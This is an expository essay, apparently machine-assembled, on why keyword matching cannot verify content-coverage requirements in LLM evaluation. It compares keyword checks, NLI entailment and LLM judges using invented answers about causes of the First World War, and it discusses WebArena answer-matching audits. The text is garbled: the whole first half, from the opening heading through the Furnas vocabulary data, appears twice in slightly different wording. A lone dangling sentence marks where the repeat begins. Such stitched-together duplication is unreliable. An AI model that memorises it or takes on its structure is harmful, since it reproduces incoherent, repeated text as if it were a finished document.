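# Content-coverage requirements that keyword matching cannot verify

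## What content-coverage requirements are and three ways to check them

A content-coverage requirement is an instruction that a text must convey certain content, in any wording. Examples include "Cover three causes of the First World War", an editor's request that an opinion piece deal with an objection, and a law ordering companies to tell customers what data they collect. People have always checked such requirements by reading. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write far more text than anyone can read, so the developers who test and train them want to automate the checking.

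The simplest program for checking content is a keyword check, which passes a text if it contains listed words, phrases or patterns. This is enough for an instruction like "Use the word *alliance*", because the program only has to find that word. It is unreliable for "Explain how alliances helped to cause the war", because a writer could explain this without the word, by describing states that had promised to fight for one another, or use the word in every paragraph without explaining anything.

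Researchers do not label this difference consistently, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. *SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, uses "content constraints" only for required terms, such as the word "beautiful", and classes a required theme or meaning under "semantic constraints". *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of instruction following in six languages, uses "Content" for the information that a reply should include or leave out. A high score on "content" can therefore mean either that a model inserts words on request or that it conveys what its user asked for.

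### Instructions that code can verify

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of instruction following. Its 541 prompts contain only "verifiable instructions", which a simple, deterministic program can check. There are 25 types, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, or including certain keywords. The benchmark is limited to these because human graders are slow and expensive, a grading model may be wrong, and there is no clear standard for an instruction like "write with a funny tone".

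One of IFEval's own examples shows what this restriction leaves unchecked. The prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requires a name, a location and a year, and sets a limit of 487 words. IFEval checks only the word limit, so a short reply that named the wrong person, or no one, would pass.

Even here the program makes mistakes. It can reject a text that meets the requirement (a false fail) or accept one that doesn't (a false pass). Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting adds asterisks and a plain string match rejects a correct reply. They added a looser score, which repeats the check after stripping asterisks, dropping the first line, dropping the last line, or some combination of these. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts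 on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one. But Zhou and colleagues also warn that the loose score can produce false passes. For example, a reply that breaks a word limit may fit within it once the program has dropped a line.

IFEval soon became too easy for models. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report scores above 80% from models with as few as two billion parameters, and conclude that developers had overfitted their models to the 25 types. Their replacement has 58 new and harder constraints, but they again kept only candidates that a Python function can easily verify. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) is stricter still. Its designers dropped a constraint about anagrams because checking it would have required a list of English words. Checking whether a response covers the causes of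 a war would require far more outside knowledge than that, so such a test would exclude it too.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check rules about format, vocabulary and syntax, including "use given keywords", and a language model to judge rules about meaning, such as "substantiate every claim". This division is sensible, but it implies that no one had a program to check the rules about meaning.

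### Four kinds of requirement

How badly a keyword check does on a content-coverage requirement depends on how much the person who set the requirement specified in advance.

Some requirements name the items to cover. For example, "Discuss alliances, militarism and nationalism as causes of the war" lets the writer choose only the wording. The remaining difficulty is that the writer may paraphrase the required content in words that the check does not list.

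Other requirements, such as "three causes," set the number of items but let the writer choose them. A complete keyword list would need every wording of every acceptable cause, and no one can list all the causes because historians continue to propose new ones and split old ones in two. Something is a cause of the war because of its relation to the war, so causes as different as a railway timetable and a royal assassination need not share any vocabulary. Because the number is set, the checker also has to notice when a writer has described one cause twice. In the scheme that Li and colleagues use, such an instruction would fall into two categories, one for information and one for counts.

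A requirement can also concern a passage's role in an argument, and the standard example is "Include a counterargument." The sentence "Nuclear plants take a decade to build" is a counterargument in an essay for nuclear power but supports the thesis of an essay against it. Keyword matching cannot distinguish the two uses because the words are identical. Phrases such as "critics argue" often accompany counterarguments, but a writer can leave them out or attach them to an objection unrelated to the thesis.

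Finally, some requirements are about balance between views, such as "present both sides fairly". A checker would have to find each view across the whole text and compare how much space the writer gives it and how strongly the writer presents it. A long polemic that ends with one sentence for the opposition includes both views but is still unbalanced.

### Three checkers

A keyword check applies a rule, such as "at least one word from each group", to a text and a list of words, and returns pass or fail. It takes very little computation, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone see why a text failed. The human work is in writing the list, which must anticipate different ways of saying the same thing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that predict events, gives a small example in which the right answer on file is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and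 a model replies "the FBI" or "F.B.I." The study notes that string matching on such answers produces both false matches and missed matches.

The other two methods try to test meaning, and both rely on entailment. A premise entails a hypothesis if a reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, which is a looser standard than logical proof. *Needle in the Web* (2025), a test of web search, adopts a definition in which a competent reader only has to judge the hypothesis "most likely true" given the text. It counts a page as mentioning a criterion (one separately judged requirement) if at least one claim extracted from the page entails that criterion.

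An NLI classifier is a model trained for natural language inference, the task of labelling a premise and a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For each pair, it outputs a probability for each label. To check coverage, an evaluator writes each required point as a hypothesis, for example "Alliances helped cause the war", and usually splits the text into passages or into atomic statements, sentences that each make a single claim. The classifier then compares each passage or statement, as a premise, with each hypothesis. The text counts as covering a point if at least one premise entails it with a probability that reaches a threshold the evaluator chooses. Forty statements and three hypotheses need 120 runs, which a single ordinary machine can finish quickly because the classifiers are small by current standards. They have known weaknesses on long texts and on pairs that share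 many words.

Someone still has to write the hypotheses. In question-answering research, a "nugget" is a fact that a good answer should contain, phrased so that an assessor can decide whether the answer contains it. A nugget makes a good hypothesis, but "three causes" is too vague because it doesn't specify which causes the text should entail.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether a text meets a stated criterion. A list of criteria for one task is a rubric. In *XIFBench*, the judge receives the instruction, the reply and a list of requirements phrased as yes-or-no questions. It returns brief observations followed by YES or NO for each question. The evaluator can state an open requirement without listing the acceptable answers, and can also tell the judge how strict to be. For example, *RENDER* (2026), an evaluation of memory in language models, instructs its judge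 to accept "Denver" when the reference answer is "Denver, CO", reject "John" when the reference answer is "John Smith", and reject when in doubt.

Judges cost more to run. *XIFBench* has 558 instructions with 1,664 requirements in each of six languages, so scoring one model takes 9,984 yes-or-no decisions from a large model. Judges are also less predictable. *RENDER* gave the same prompt to a second judge, and the two agreed on 90.7% of 516 items, so the verdict on roughly one item in eleven depended on the choice of judge. Judges can also accept text that is on the right topic but lacks the required content. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test on legal citations, found that models accepted pages that dealt with the right dispute but did not contain the required proposition.

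### One instruction, four answers

The answers in the following example are invented, and the verdicts come from reading them rather than running a model. The instruction is "cover three causes of the First World War". A text passes the keyword check if it contains all three of the words *alliances*, *militarism* and *nationalism*.

The paraphrased answer reads: "The great powers had promised to fight for one another, so a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in the rest. Generals had great sway over governments, and their plans pushed each side to strike before the other was ready. Many Serbs wanted one state for all South Slavs, and that ambition led to the murder at Sarajevo that set off the war."

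The bare-mention answer reads: "Alliances, militarism and nationalism come up in every course on the First World War. Students should learn all three terms before the exam."

The two-cause answer reads: "A web of alliances turned a Balkan dispute into a war between the great powers. Nationalism among the South Slavs had made that dispute dangerous in the first place."

The off-list answer reads: "Rivalry over colonies had set Germany against Britain and France. The retreat of the Ottoman Empire left Austria-Hungary and Russia competing for the Balkans. And German leaders, afraid that Russia would soon be too strong to beat, preferred a war in 1914 to a later one."

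| Answer | Listed words found | Keyword verdict | What entailment of "X helped cause the war" would require | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 0 of 3 | Fail (false fail) | Linking promises to fight with alliances, the sway of generals with militarism, and the wish for a Slav state with nationalism; all three then hold | Pass |
| Bare mention | 3 of 3 | Pass (false pass) | A sentence connecting each term with the outbreak of war; there is none, so none of the three holds | Fail |
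| Two causes | 2 of 3 | Fail (correct) | A statement about militarism as well; only alliances and nationalism hold | Fail |
| Off-list | 0 of 3 | Fail (false fail) | Hypotheses about colonies, the Ottoman retreat and fear of Russia; the three listed causes do not hold | Pass |

The keyword check gets only one of the four answers right, and that one by luck. The two-cause answer has partial coverage because some of the required content is present and some is missing. If the writer adds "Militarism is a topic for another day", the check passes the answer even though the writer has stated the omission. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of models developing ideas over several turns, reports this problem in real data. It classes required and forbidden terms among the constraints that need interpretation, since finding a term does not show whether the writer is using it, restating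 the rule or denying the point.

Entailment solves the problems of the paraphrased answer and the bare mention, but it helps less with the off-list answer. If an evaluator writes hypotheses only for alliances, militarism and nationalism, a good answer that picks other causes still fails, because the evaluator has only replaced a list of words with a list of meanings. The evaluator could instead extract whatever causes the writer proposes and count them, but then a text that says sunspots helped cause the war would get credit for that cause. Entailment tests only whether a claim is in the text, and judging whether sunspots belong among the causes takes some knowledge of history. An LLM judge has such knowledge, which is its main advantage on open kinds, though its knowledge can be wrong and it can misread the text.

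The requirement itself can also be ambiguous. Suppose the answer had been "The causes were alliances, militarism and nationalism." That sentence entails all three hypotheses, but evaluators may call it a superficial mention, one that names a topic without giving the required content about it. A quiz marker would probably accept it as covering three causes, and a history teacher would not. No checker can resolve this, because the instruction leaves open whether naming a cause is enough. Anyone who wants explanations must include them in the criterion, for instance "the text explains how alliances spread the conflict", so that the hypothesis requires more than a list of nouns.

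### What a longer list buys

The natural response to a false fail is to add the missing words. Suppose the evaluator expands *alliances* to include "allies", "treaty" and "promised to fight", *militarism* to include "generals" and "arms race", and *nationalism* to include "Slavs" and "independence". A text now passes if it contains at least one term from each group, so the paraphrased answer correctly passes.

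So does the following passage, which contains no cause of the war: "By the end of 1918 the Allies had won. Their generals had dictated an armistice, and the South Slavs had founded a state of their own."

Under a rule of "at least one word from each group", adding a word to a list can turn a fail into a pass but never a pass into a fail. So on any fixed set of texts, a longer list can remove false fails and add false passes, but never the reverse. The evaluator can also require each word to appear near "cause" or "led to". That removes some of the false passes, but it brings back false fails for writers who explain causation in other terms.

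How bad the trade is depends on how much people's wording varies. On this there is good evidence, and it is older than language models. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1983), in *Statistical Semantics*, four researchers at Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how often a computer user would guess the name that a designer had given to a command or a file. They asked 48 typing and high-school students to describe corrections to a text, 337 university students to describe common objects, 30 homemakers to classify items for sale, and 24 cooks to index recipes. Then they calculated the chance that two people picked at random had used the same word for the same thing. If a share *p*ᵢ of people use word *i* for an object, that chance is

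*r* = Σ *p*ᵢ².

The chance that two people chose the same word was 0.07 for the five basic editing operations, 0.12 for common objects, 0.14 for items on sale and 0.18 for recipes. Expert cooks chose no better index words than novices did. Even a student who met the same sort of correction twice used the same verb only about a third of the time. A later article by Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, found the chance to be below 0.20 in all five domains it covered.

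Choosing the word carefully helps, up to a limit. The sum *r* includes the square of the most popular word's share, so that share cannot exceed √*r*. The limit is 0.42 for recipes and 0.27 for the editing operations. No expert or program can find a single word that does better, because users choose different words.

Accepting more words for each item improves a keyword check, but slowly. In the 1983 data, even 15 names for each common object covered only 60 to 80 percent of the words people used. If a requirement names three items and each independently has a 60 to 80 percent chance of a match, all three match 22 to 51 percent of the time. The check then wrongly fails 49 to 78 percent of good answers.

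I would not want that calculation taken as a forecast.

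## What content-coverage requirements are and three ways to check them

A content-coverage requirement is an instruction to convey certain content in a text, in whatever words. Examples include an essay prompt to "cover three causes of the First World War", an editor's request that an opinion piece deal with an objection, and a law that orders companies to tell customers what data they collect. People have always checked such requirements by reading. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write far more text than anyone can read, so the developers who test and train them want a program to do the checking.

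The simplest program is a keyword check, which passes a text if it contains listed words, phrases or patterns. This is enough for an instruction such as "Use the word *alliance*", but not for "Explain how alliances helped to cause the war". A writer can give that explanation without the word *alliance*, by describing states that had promised to fight for one another, or can use the word in every paragraph and explain nothing.

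Researchers do not label this difference consistently, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. *SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, uses "content constraints" only for required terms, such as the word "beautiful", and "semantic constraints" for a required theme or meaning. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of instruction following in six languages, uses "Content" for the information that a reply should include or leave out. A high "content" score can therefore mean either that a model inserts words on request or that it conveys what its user asked for.

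### Instructions that code can verify

IFEval, one of the best-known tests of instruction following, contains only instructions of the *alliance* sort. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, with 541 prompts and 25 types of what they call verifiable instructions. These are instructions that a simple, deterministic program can check, such as "write more than 400 words", "use no commas" or "include these keywords". They chose this restriction because human graders are slow and expensive, a grading model may be wrong, and the standard behind an instruction like "write with a funny tone" is unclear.

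One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requires a name, a location and a year, and sets a limit of 487 words. Because of the restriction, IFEval checks only the word limit, so a short reply that named the wrong man, or no man at all, would pass.

Even here the program makes two kinds of mistakes. A false fail is when the checker rejects a text that meets the requirement, and a false pass is when it accepts one that does not. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting adds asterisks to the string, and a plain string match rejects a correct reply. They therefore added a looser score, which repeats the check after removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, followed every instruction in 76.9% of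 prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one. But Zhou and colleagues warn that the loose score is likely to accept wrong replies, such as one that meets a word limit only after the program removes a line.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, report IFEval scores above 80% from models with as few as two billion parameters, and conclude that most models overfit to its 25 instruction types. Their replacement has 58 new, harder constraints but, like IFEval, includes only those that a program can easily verify. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) is stricter still. It leaves out a constraint about anagrams because the program would have needed to know which rearrangements of letters are English words. Checking whether a response covers the causes of a war would require far more outside knowledge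 than that.

Other test designers divide the checking between code and a language model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote code to check rules about format, vocabulary and syntax, including "use given keywords", and had a language model judge rules about meaning, such as "substantiate every claim". This division is sensible, and by making it they acknowledge that simple code is not enough to check the rules about meaning.

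### Four kinds of requirement

Content-coverage requirements differ in how much the person setting them specifies in advance, and this determines how poorly a keyword check will work.

Some requirements name the items a text must cover, as in "Discuss alliances, militarism and nationalism as causes of the war." The writer chooses only what to say about them and how. The main difficulty for a keyword check is then paraphrase, because a text can cover the required content in words that the check does not list.

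Other requirements ask for a set number of items but let the writer choose them, as "three causes" does. A complete keyword list would need every wording of every acceptable cause, but no one can list all the causes because historians continue to propose new ones and split old ones in two. Something is a cause of the war because of its relation to the war, and causes as different as a railway timetable and a dynastic murder need not share any vocabulary. Because the requirement sets a number, the checker also has to notice when a writer has described one cause twice. In the scheme that Li and colleagues use, such an instruction would fall under two categories, one for information and one for counts.

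A requirement can also concern a passage's role in an argument. The standard example is "Include a counterargument." The sentence "Nuclear plants take a decade to build" is a counterargument in an essay for nuclear power and support in an essay against it. Keyword matching cannot distinguish the two uses because the words are identical. Phrases such as "critics argue" often accompany counterarguments, but a writer can leave them out or attach them to an objection unrelated to the thesis.

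Finally, a requirement may be about balance between views, such as "present both sides fairly". A checker would have to find each view and compare, across the whole text, how much space the writer gives each one and how strongly the writer presents it. A long polemic that ends with one sentence for the opposition includes both views but is still unbalanced.

### Three checkers

A keyword check tests a text against a list, using a rule such as "at least one word from each group", and returns pass or fail. It takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone see why a text failed. The human work is in writing the list, which must anticipate different wordings. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that predict events, gives a small example in which the recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model replies "the FBI" or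 "F.B.I." String matching on such answers rejects some correct ones and accepts some wrong ones.

The other two methods try to test meaning, and both use entailment. A premise entails a hypothesis if a reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, which is a looser standard than logical proof. *Needle in the Web* (2025), a test of web search, adopts a definition that only requires a competent reader to judge the hypothesis "most likely true" given the text. It counts a page as mentioning a criterion (a single requirement, judged separately) when at least one claim extracted from the page entails that criterion.

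An NLI (natural language inference) classifier is a model trained to take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and give the probabilities that their relationship is entailment, contradiction or neutral. To check coverage, an evaluator writes each required point as a hypothesis, such as "Alliances helped cause the war". The evaluator can also split the text into atomic statements, which each make a single claim, and run the classifier on every statement paired with every hypothesis. The text covers a point if at least one statement has a probability of entailment that reaches a threshold the evaluator has chosen. Checking forty statements against three hypotheses takes 120 runs, which one ordinary machine can do quickly because these models are small by current standards. The classifiers have known weaknesses on long texts and on pairs that share many words.

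Someone still has to write the hypotheses. In question-answering research, evaluators use the term "nugget" for a fact that a good answer should contain, phrased so that an assessor can decide whether the answer contains it. A nugget makes a good hypothesis, but "three causes" is too vague because it doesn't specify which causes the text should entail.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether a text meets a stated criterion. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task. In *XIFBench*, the judge receives the instruction, the reply and a list of requirements phrased as yes-or-no questions. It returns brief observations and a YES or NO for each requirement. The evaluator can state an open requirement without listing the acceptable answers, and can set how strict the judge should be. For example, the prompt in *RENDER* (2026), an evaluation of memory in language models,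 instructs the judge to accept "Denver" when the reference answer is "Denver, CO", to reject "John" when the reference answer is "John Smith", and to reject when in doubt.

Judges require more computation. *XIFBench* has 1,664 requirements and applies them in each of six languages, so scoring one model takes 9,984 yes-or-no decisions from a large model. Judges are also less predictable. In *RENDER*, two judges given the same prompt agreed on 90.7% of 516 items, so the verdict on roughly one item in eleven depended on the choice of judge. Judges can also accept text that is on the right topic but lacks the required content. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test on legal citations, found models accepting pages that dealt with the right dispute but did not contain the required proposition.

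### One instruction, four answers

The answers in the following example are invented, and the verdicts come from reading them, not from running any model. A teacher who wants each cause explained gives the instruction "cover three causes of the First World War". A text passes the keyword check if it contains all three of the words *alliances*, *militarism* and *nationalism*.

The paraphrased answer reads: "The great powers had promised to fight for one another, so a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in the rest. Generals had great sway over governments, and their plans pushed each side to strike before the other was ready. Many Serbs wanted one state for all South Slavs, and that ambition led to the murder at Sarajevo that set off the war."

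The bare-mention answer reads: "Alliances, militarism and nationalism come up in every course on the First World War. Students should learn all three terms before the exam."

The two-cause answer reads: "A web of alliances turned a Balkan dispute into a war between the great powers. Nationalism among the South Slavs had made that dispute dangerous in the first place."

The off-list answer reads: "Rivalry over colonies had set Germany against Britain and France. The retreat of the Ottoman Empire left Austria-Hungary and Russia competing for the Balkans. And German leaders, afraid that Russia would soon be too strong to beat, preferred a war in 1914 to a later one."

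| Answer | Listed words found | Keyword verdict | What entailment of "X helped cause the war" would require | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 0 of 3 | Fail (false fail) | Linking promises to fight with alliances, the sway of generals with militarism, and the wish for a Slav state with nationalism; all three then hold | Pass |
| Bare mention | 3 of 3 | Pass (false pass) | A sentence connecting each term with the outbreak of war; there is none, so none of the three holds | Fail |
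| Two causes | 2 of 3 | Fail (correct) | A statement about militarism as well; only alliances and nationalism hold | Fail |
| Off-list | 0 of 3 | Fail (false fail) | New hypotheses about colonies, the Ottoman retreat and fear of Russia; the three listed causes do not hold | Pass |

The keyword check gets only one of the four answers right, and only by luck. The two-cause answer has partial coverage, meaning that some of the required content is missing. If the writer adds the sentence "Militarism is a topic for another day", the check passes the answer, even though that sentence says militarism is left out. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of models developing ideas over several turns, encountered the same problem. It classes required and forbidden terms among the constraints that need interpretation, because the presence of a term does not distinguish real use from a restatement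 of the rule or a denial.

Entailment solves the problems of the paraphrased answer and the bare mention, but it helps less with the off-list answer. An evaluator who writes hypotheses only for alliances, militarism and nationalism is still using a fixed list, of meanings instead of keywords, so a good answer that picks other causes fails. The evaluator could instead extract whatever causes the writer proposes and count them, but then false causes would count too. A text with the sentence "Sunspots helped cause the war" entails that sunspots helped cause the war. Entailment tests only whether the text makes a claim, and the checker needs some knowledge of history to judge whether sunspots were a cause. An LLM judge has such knowledge from its training, which is its main advantage on open kinds, though it makes mistakes of fact and of reading.

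The requirement itself can also be ambiguous. The bare-mention answer is a superficial mention, which means that the writer names the topic without giving the required content about it. Suppose the answer had been "The causes were alliances, militarism and nationalism." That sentence entails all three hypotheses. A quiz marker would probably accept that it covers three causes, but the history teacher would not. No checker can settle this from the word "cover" alone. Anyone who wants explanations needs to include them in the criterion, for instance "the text explains how alliances spread the conflict". A list of nouns would not meet that criterion.

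### What a longer list buys

Evaluators naturally respond to a false fail by adding the missing words. For example, they might add "allies", "treaty" and "promised to fight" to *alliances*, "generals" and "arms race" to *militarism*, and "Slavs" and "independence" to *nationalism*. A text now passes if it matches one term from each group, so the paraphrased answer correctly passes.

So does this passage, which gives no cause of the war: "By the end of 1918 the Allies had won. Their generals had dictated an armistice, and the South Slavs had founded a state of their own."

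Under a rule of "at least one word from each group", adding a word to a group can turn a fail into a pass but never a pass into a fail. On any fixed set of texts, a longer list therefore never increases the number of false fails and never reduces the number of false passes. The evaluator can remove some false passes by requiring each word to appear near "cause" or "led to", but this brings back false fails for writers who explain causation in other terms.

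How bad the trade is depends on how much people's wording varies. On this there is good evidence, and it is older than language models. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1983), in *Statistical Semantics*, wanted to know how often a computer user would hit on the name that a designer had given to a command or a file. The four researchers, at Bell Laboratories, asked 48 secretarial and high-school students to describe corrections to a text, 337 university students to describe common objects, 30 homemakers to classify items for sale, and 24 cooks of varying skill to index recipes. Then they calculated the chance that two people picked at random had used the same word for the same thing. If a share *p*ᵢ of people use word *i* for an object, that chance is

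*r* = Σ *p*ᵢ².

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, report that the chance of two people choosing the same word for the same thing was below 0.20 in all five domains studied. It was 0.07 for the five basic editing operations, 0.12 for common objects, 0.14 for items on sale and 0.18 for recipes. Expert cooks chose no better index words than novices did. Even the same student, meeting the same sort of correction twice, used the same verb for it about a third of the time.

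Choosing the word carefully helps only up to a limit. The sum *r* includes the square of the most popular word's share, so that share cannot exceed √*r*, which is 0.42 for recipes and 0.27 for the editing operations. No expert or program can find a single word that does better, because users themselves choose different words.

Accepting more words for each item improves a keyword check, but slowly. In the 1983 data, even 15 names for each common object covered only 60 to 80 percent of the words people used. If a requirement names three items, and each independently has a 60 to 80 percent chance of a match, all three match in only 22 to 51 percent of good answers. The check would wrongly fail the other 49 to 78 percent.

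That calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It is based on single words, whereas an answer of several paragraphs contains many words, any of which could match the list, sometimes by accident. On the other hand, whole sentences vary even more than names do. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) mentions a group of linguists who listed 7,000 ways to ask a database about programmers who work for department managers, all in common words and syntax.

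The same data also bear on false passes. When two people used the same word, they meant the same thing 62 percent of the time for items on sale and 52 percent for common objects, but only 15 percent for 25 closely related editing operations. People use the same words for similar things. This is a problem for the war example, because the causes of a war, its course and its consequences involve the same armies, treaties and peoples.

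However, Furnas and colleagues found that rarer words tended to be slightly more precise than common ones, so later additions to a list need not be the worst. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) warns that added terms can bring in unintended meanings and quickly degrade a search, but it also cites experiments on small databases in which more index terms found more of the right items with no overall loss of precision. Precision is the share of returned items that are right, so it can stay the same while the number of wrong items grows. That is acceptable in a search, because a person looks through the results and discards the wrong ones, but nobody does this for an automatic pass-or-fail check.

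## Required answers in web-agent tests: searching the reply for a string

A keyword check is most likely to work when the required content is a name, a number or a short phrase, because there are far fewer ways to write an email address, for example, than to describe a recipe or the causes of a war. Tests of web agents contain hundreds of such requirements. A web agent is a language model that operates a browser by reading pages, clicking and typing, then reports what it found.

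*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most widely used of these tests. (The first author is not the Zhou of IFEval.) The researchers ran copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's back office on their own servers to keep the content fixed. They wrote 812 tasks. Some require a change to a site, and a program inspects the site afterwards. Others require an answer to a question, and the checker compares the agent's reply with a reference answer.

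### Three ways to compare a reply with an answer

The strictest comparison is `exact_match`. In one task, the agent must name the customer who has cancelled the most orders, and the reference answer is "Samantha Jones". The program gives one point if the reply is identical to that string and zero otherwise.

The next check, `must_include`, is a plain keyword search. One task gives a phone number and asks for the customer's name and email address. The program gives the point if the reply contains both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", whatever else it contains. When Zhou and colleagues had five computer science students try a sample of the tasks, some gave only a name when asked for a name and an email address. Searching for both strings always catches this kind of partial answer.

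The third comparison, `fuzzy_match`, uses an LLM judge. One task asks for the walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh, with the references "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". GPT-4 receives the question, the reference and the reply, and labels the reply correct, partially correct or incorrect. Only "correct" earns the point. Zhou and colleagues use a model here because people write durations in many ways, such as "2:58" or "2 hour 58 minutes", and because the checker has to confirm that each time goes with the right way of travelling. A reply that swapped the two times would contain both strings but be wrong.

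The researchers compared 40 verdicts by the judge, GPT-4, with their own and agreed with 39. But much of the judging was easy. Of the 82 tasks that needed the judge, 49 had a date or duration as the answer, so GPT-4 only had to recognise the same value in another format. It made no mistakes on 1,800 computer-generated examples of that kind.

### How the checks go wrong

`exact_match` rejects the correct reply "The customer is Samantha Jones" because of the extra words. `must_include` tolerates those but would reject "Miller, Sean" if the required string were "Sean Miller". Both replies are invented, but agents run into the same problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It listed all five correctly, but WebArena scored the run as a failure.

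A string search can also pass wrong answers. A search for "10" succeeds on a reply that says "100", an example from *TIMEWARP*, a later web-agent test (Ishmam and Marino, 2026). The search also succeeds when the right answer appears among wrong ones, as when the answer is Sean Miller and an unsure agent names him along with two other customers. This matters because WebArena uses `must_include` in 176 tasks and `exact_match` in only 45, according to *Surfer 2*, a report on a commercial agent (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025).

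Some wrong verdicts come from faults in the task or its reference answer, not from string matching. Andreux and colleagues found a task whose reference answer was 24 orders when the right number was 21, so a correct reply would fail under any method of comparison. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a harder test on the same sites, cites earlier work that found ambiguous instructions or annotation errors in about 20% of WebArena's tasks. In one, the agent has to buy the highest-rated product under $20 in a category. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and failed, because the reference answer was that the site could not sort by rating.

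### What reviewers found in the failed runs

In 2026 two teams went back over runs that the automatic checkers had failed.

Dong and colleagues took 150 failed runs from five benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled all 150, with access to the agent's actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed and a sample of 30 on which they had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The final labels for these 104 runs came from the people, with a majority vote where the groups differed. The remaining 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

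In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena, once per task in each of four settings. The settings varied the prompts and the number of steps allowed. People then reviewed every failed run and sent ambiguous cases to a second reviewer.

| Audit | Failed runs reviewed | Successes that the checker had rejected | Share |
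|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, WebArena only | 23 | 5 | 21.7% |
| Dong and colleagues, all five benchmarks | 150 | 16 | 10.7% |
| Gan and colleagues, WebArena-Lite | 468 | 47 | 10.0% |

The 21.7% figure is based on five runs. Its 95% interval, calculated with the method Dong and colleagues use for their overall results, runs from about 10% to 42%, and they warn against treating the rates for single benchmarks as calibrated estimates. The audit also reports 21.7% wrong verdicts for AssistantBench, a test on the open web, but the cause was different. Five of its 23 failed runs had met obstacles such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls, and the reviewers found no case in which its answer matching had rejected a correct reply.

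Gan and colleagues' figure of about 10% comes from a much larger sample, but its 468 cases are not all independent. Each task appears in all four settings, so one badly written reference answer could account for four of the 47 overturned failures. The 47 also include runs in which the checker missed a change to a site, or in which the agent did the work and then ended the run with an invalid command. The share due to string matching alone must therefore be somewhat lower than 10%, but Gan and colleagues do not break the total down by cause.

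I still think the problem is serious. In the best of the four settings, review raised successes from 51 to 63 out of 165. Across the settings, 15.5% to 24.6% of the successes that reviewers recognised had originally counted as failures. The problem also tends to grow as agents improve, because a checker can only wrongly reject successful runs, and better agents produce more of them.

Deciding what counts as success was not easy for the reviewers either. On the 104 runs that all four of Dong and colleagues' reviewers labelled, Claude judged 7.7% of the failure verdicts to be wrong and one of the human groups judged 20.2% to be wrong. (These figures include broken tasks.)

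Neither team looked at runs that had passed, so their corrections could only raise scores. How often WebArena accepts a wrong reply remains unknown, which is a serious gap because many of its tasks accept the right string anywhere in the reply.

### Cleaning up the text first

The easiest fix is to normalise the reply, which means converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form before comparing. Ishmam and Marino do this in TimeWarp, which has 231 goals, each tested on six versions of the same websites. Their program removes differences in capitals, accents, quotation marks, spacing and formatting. It then searches for whole words, so "10" no longer matches inside "100". A separate function reads numbers, so that "thirteen" can match "13", and another compares lists with or without regard to order. Code like this handles 229 of the goals, and an LLM judge handles the two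 that need a subjective judgment.

Ishmam and Marino also tested each check before using it. For every goal, language models drafted the check, three correct replies in varied wording, and three wrong replies that were nearly right. Another model looked for replies that the check would misjudge, and the two researchers reviewed the cases it flagged. They used a check only once it accepted the correct replies and rejected both the near misses and the right answers to other goals. In the process, they corrected five wrong reference answers.

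In the headline result, the code agreed with GPT-5.1, acting as judge, on 99.87% of a set of runs. This is good evidence that the code rarely rejects a correct reply, but very little evidence about how it handles wrong ones. The runs came from an agent that had been given the desired outcome and a plan for reaching it, and GPT-5.1 passed 98.57% of them, so a program that accepted every reply would have agreed with the judge 98.57% of the time. The near-miss tests are more informative about wrong replies.

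Normalisation does not identify what a string refers to in a sentence. Whole-word matching distinguishes 10 from 100, but not the 10 that answers the question from a 10 that counts something else. A reply with the travel times swapped would still contain the right strings. TimeWarp's checks can also forbid particular wrong answers, but a reply that mentions one to rule it out may then fail, and Ishmam and Marino had to look for such cases.

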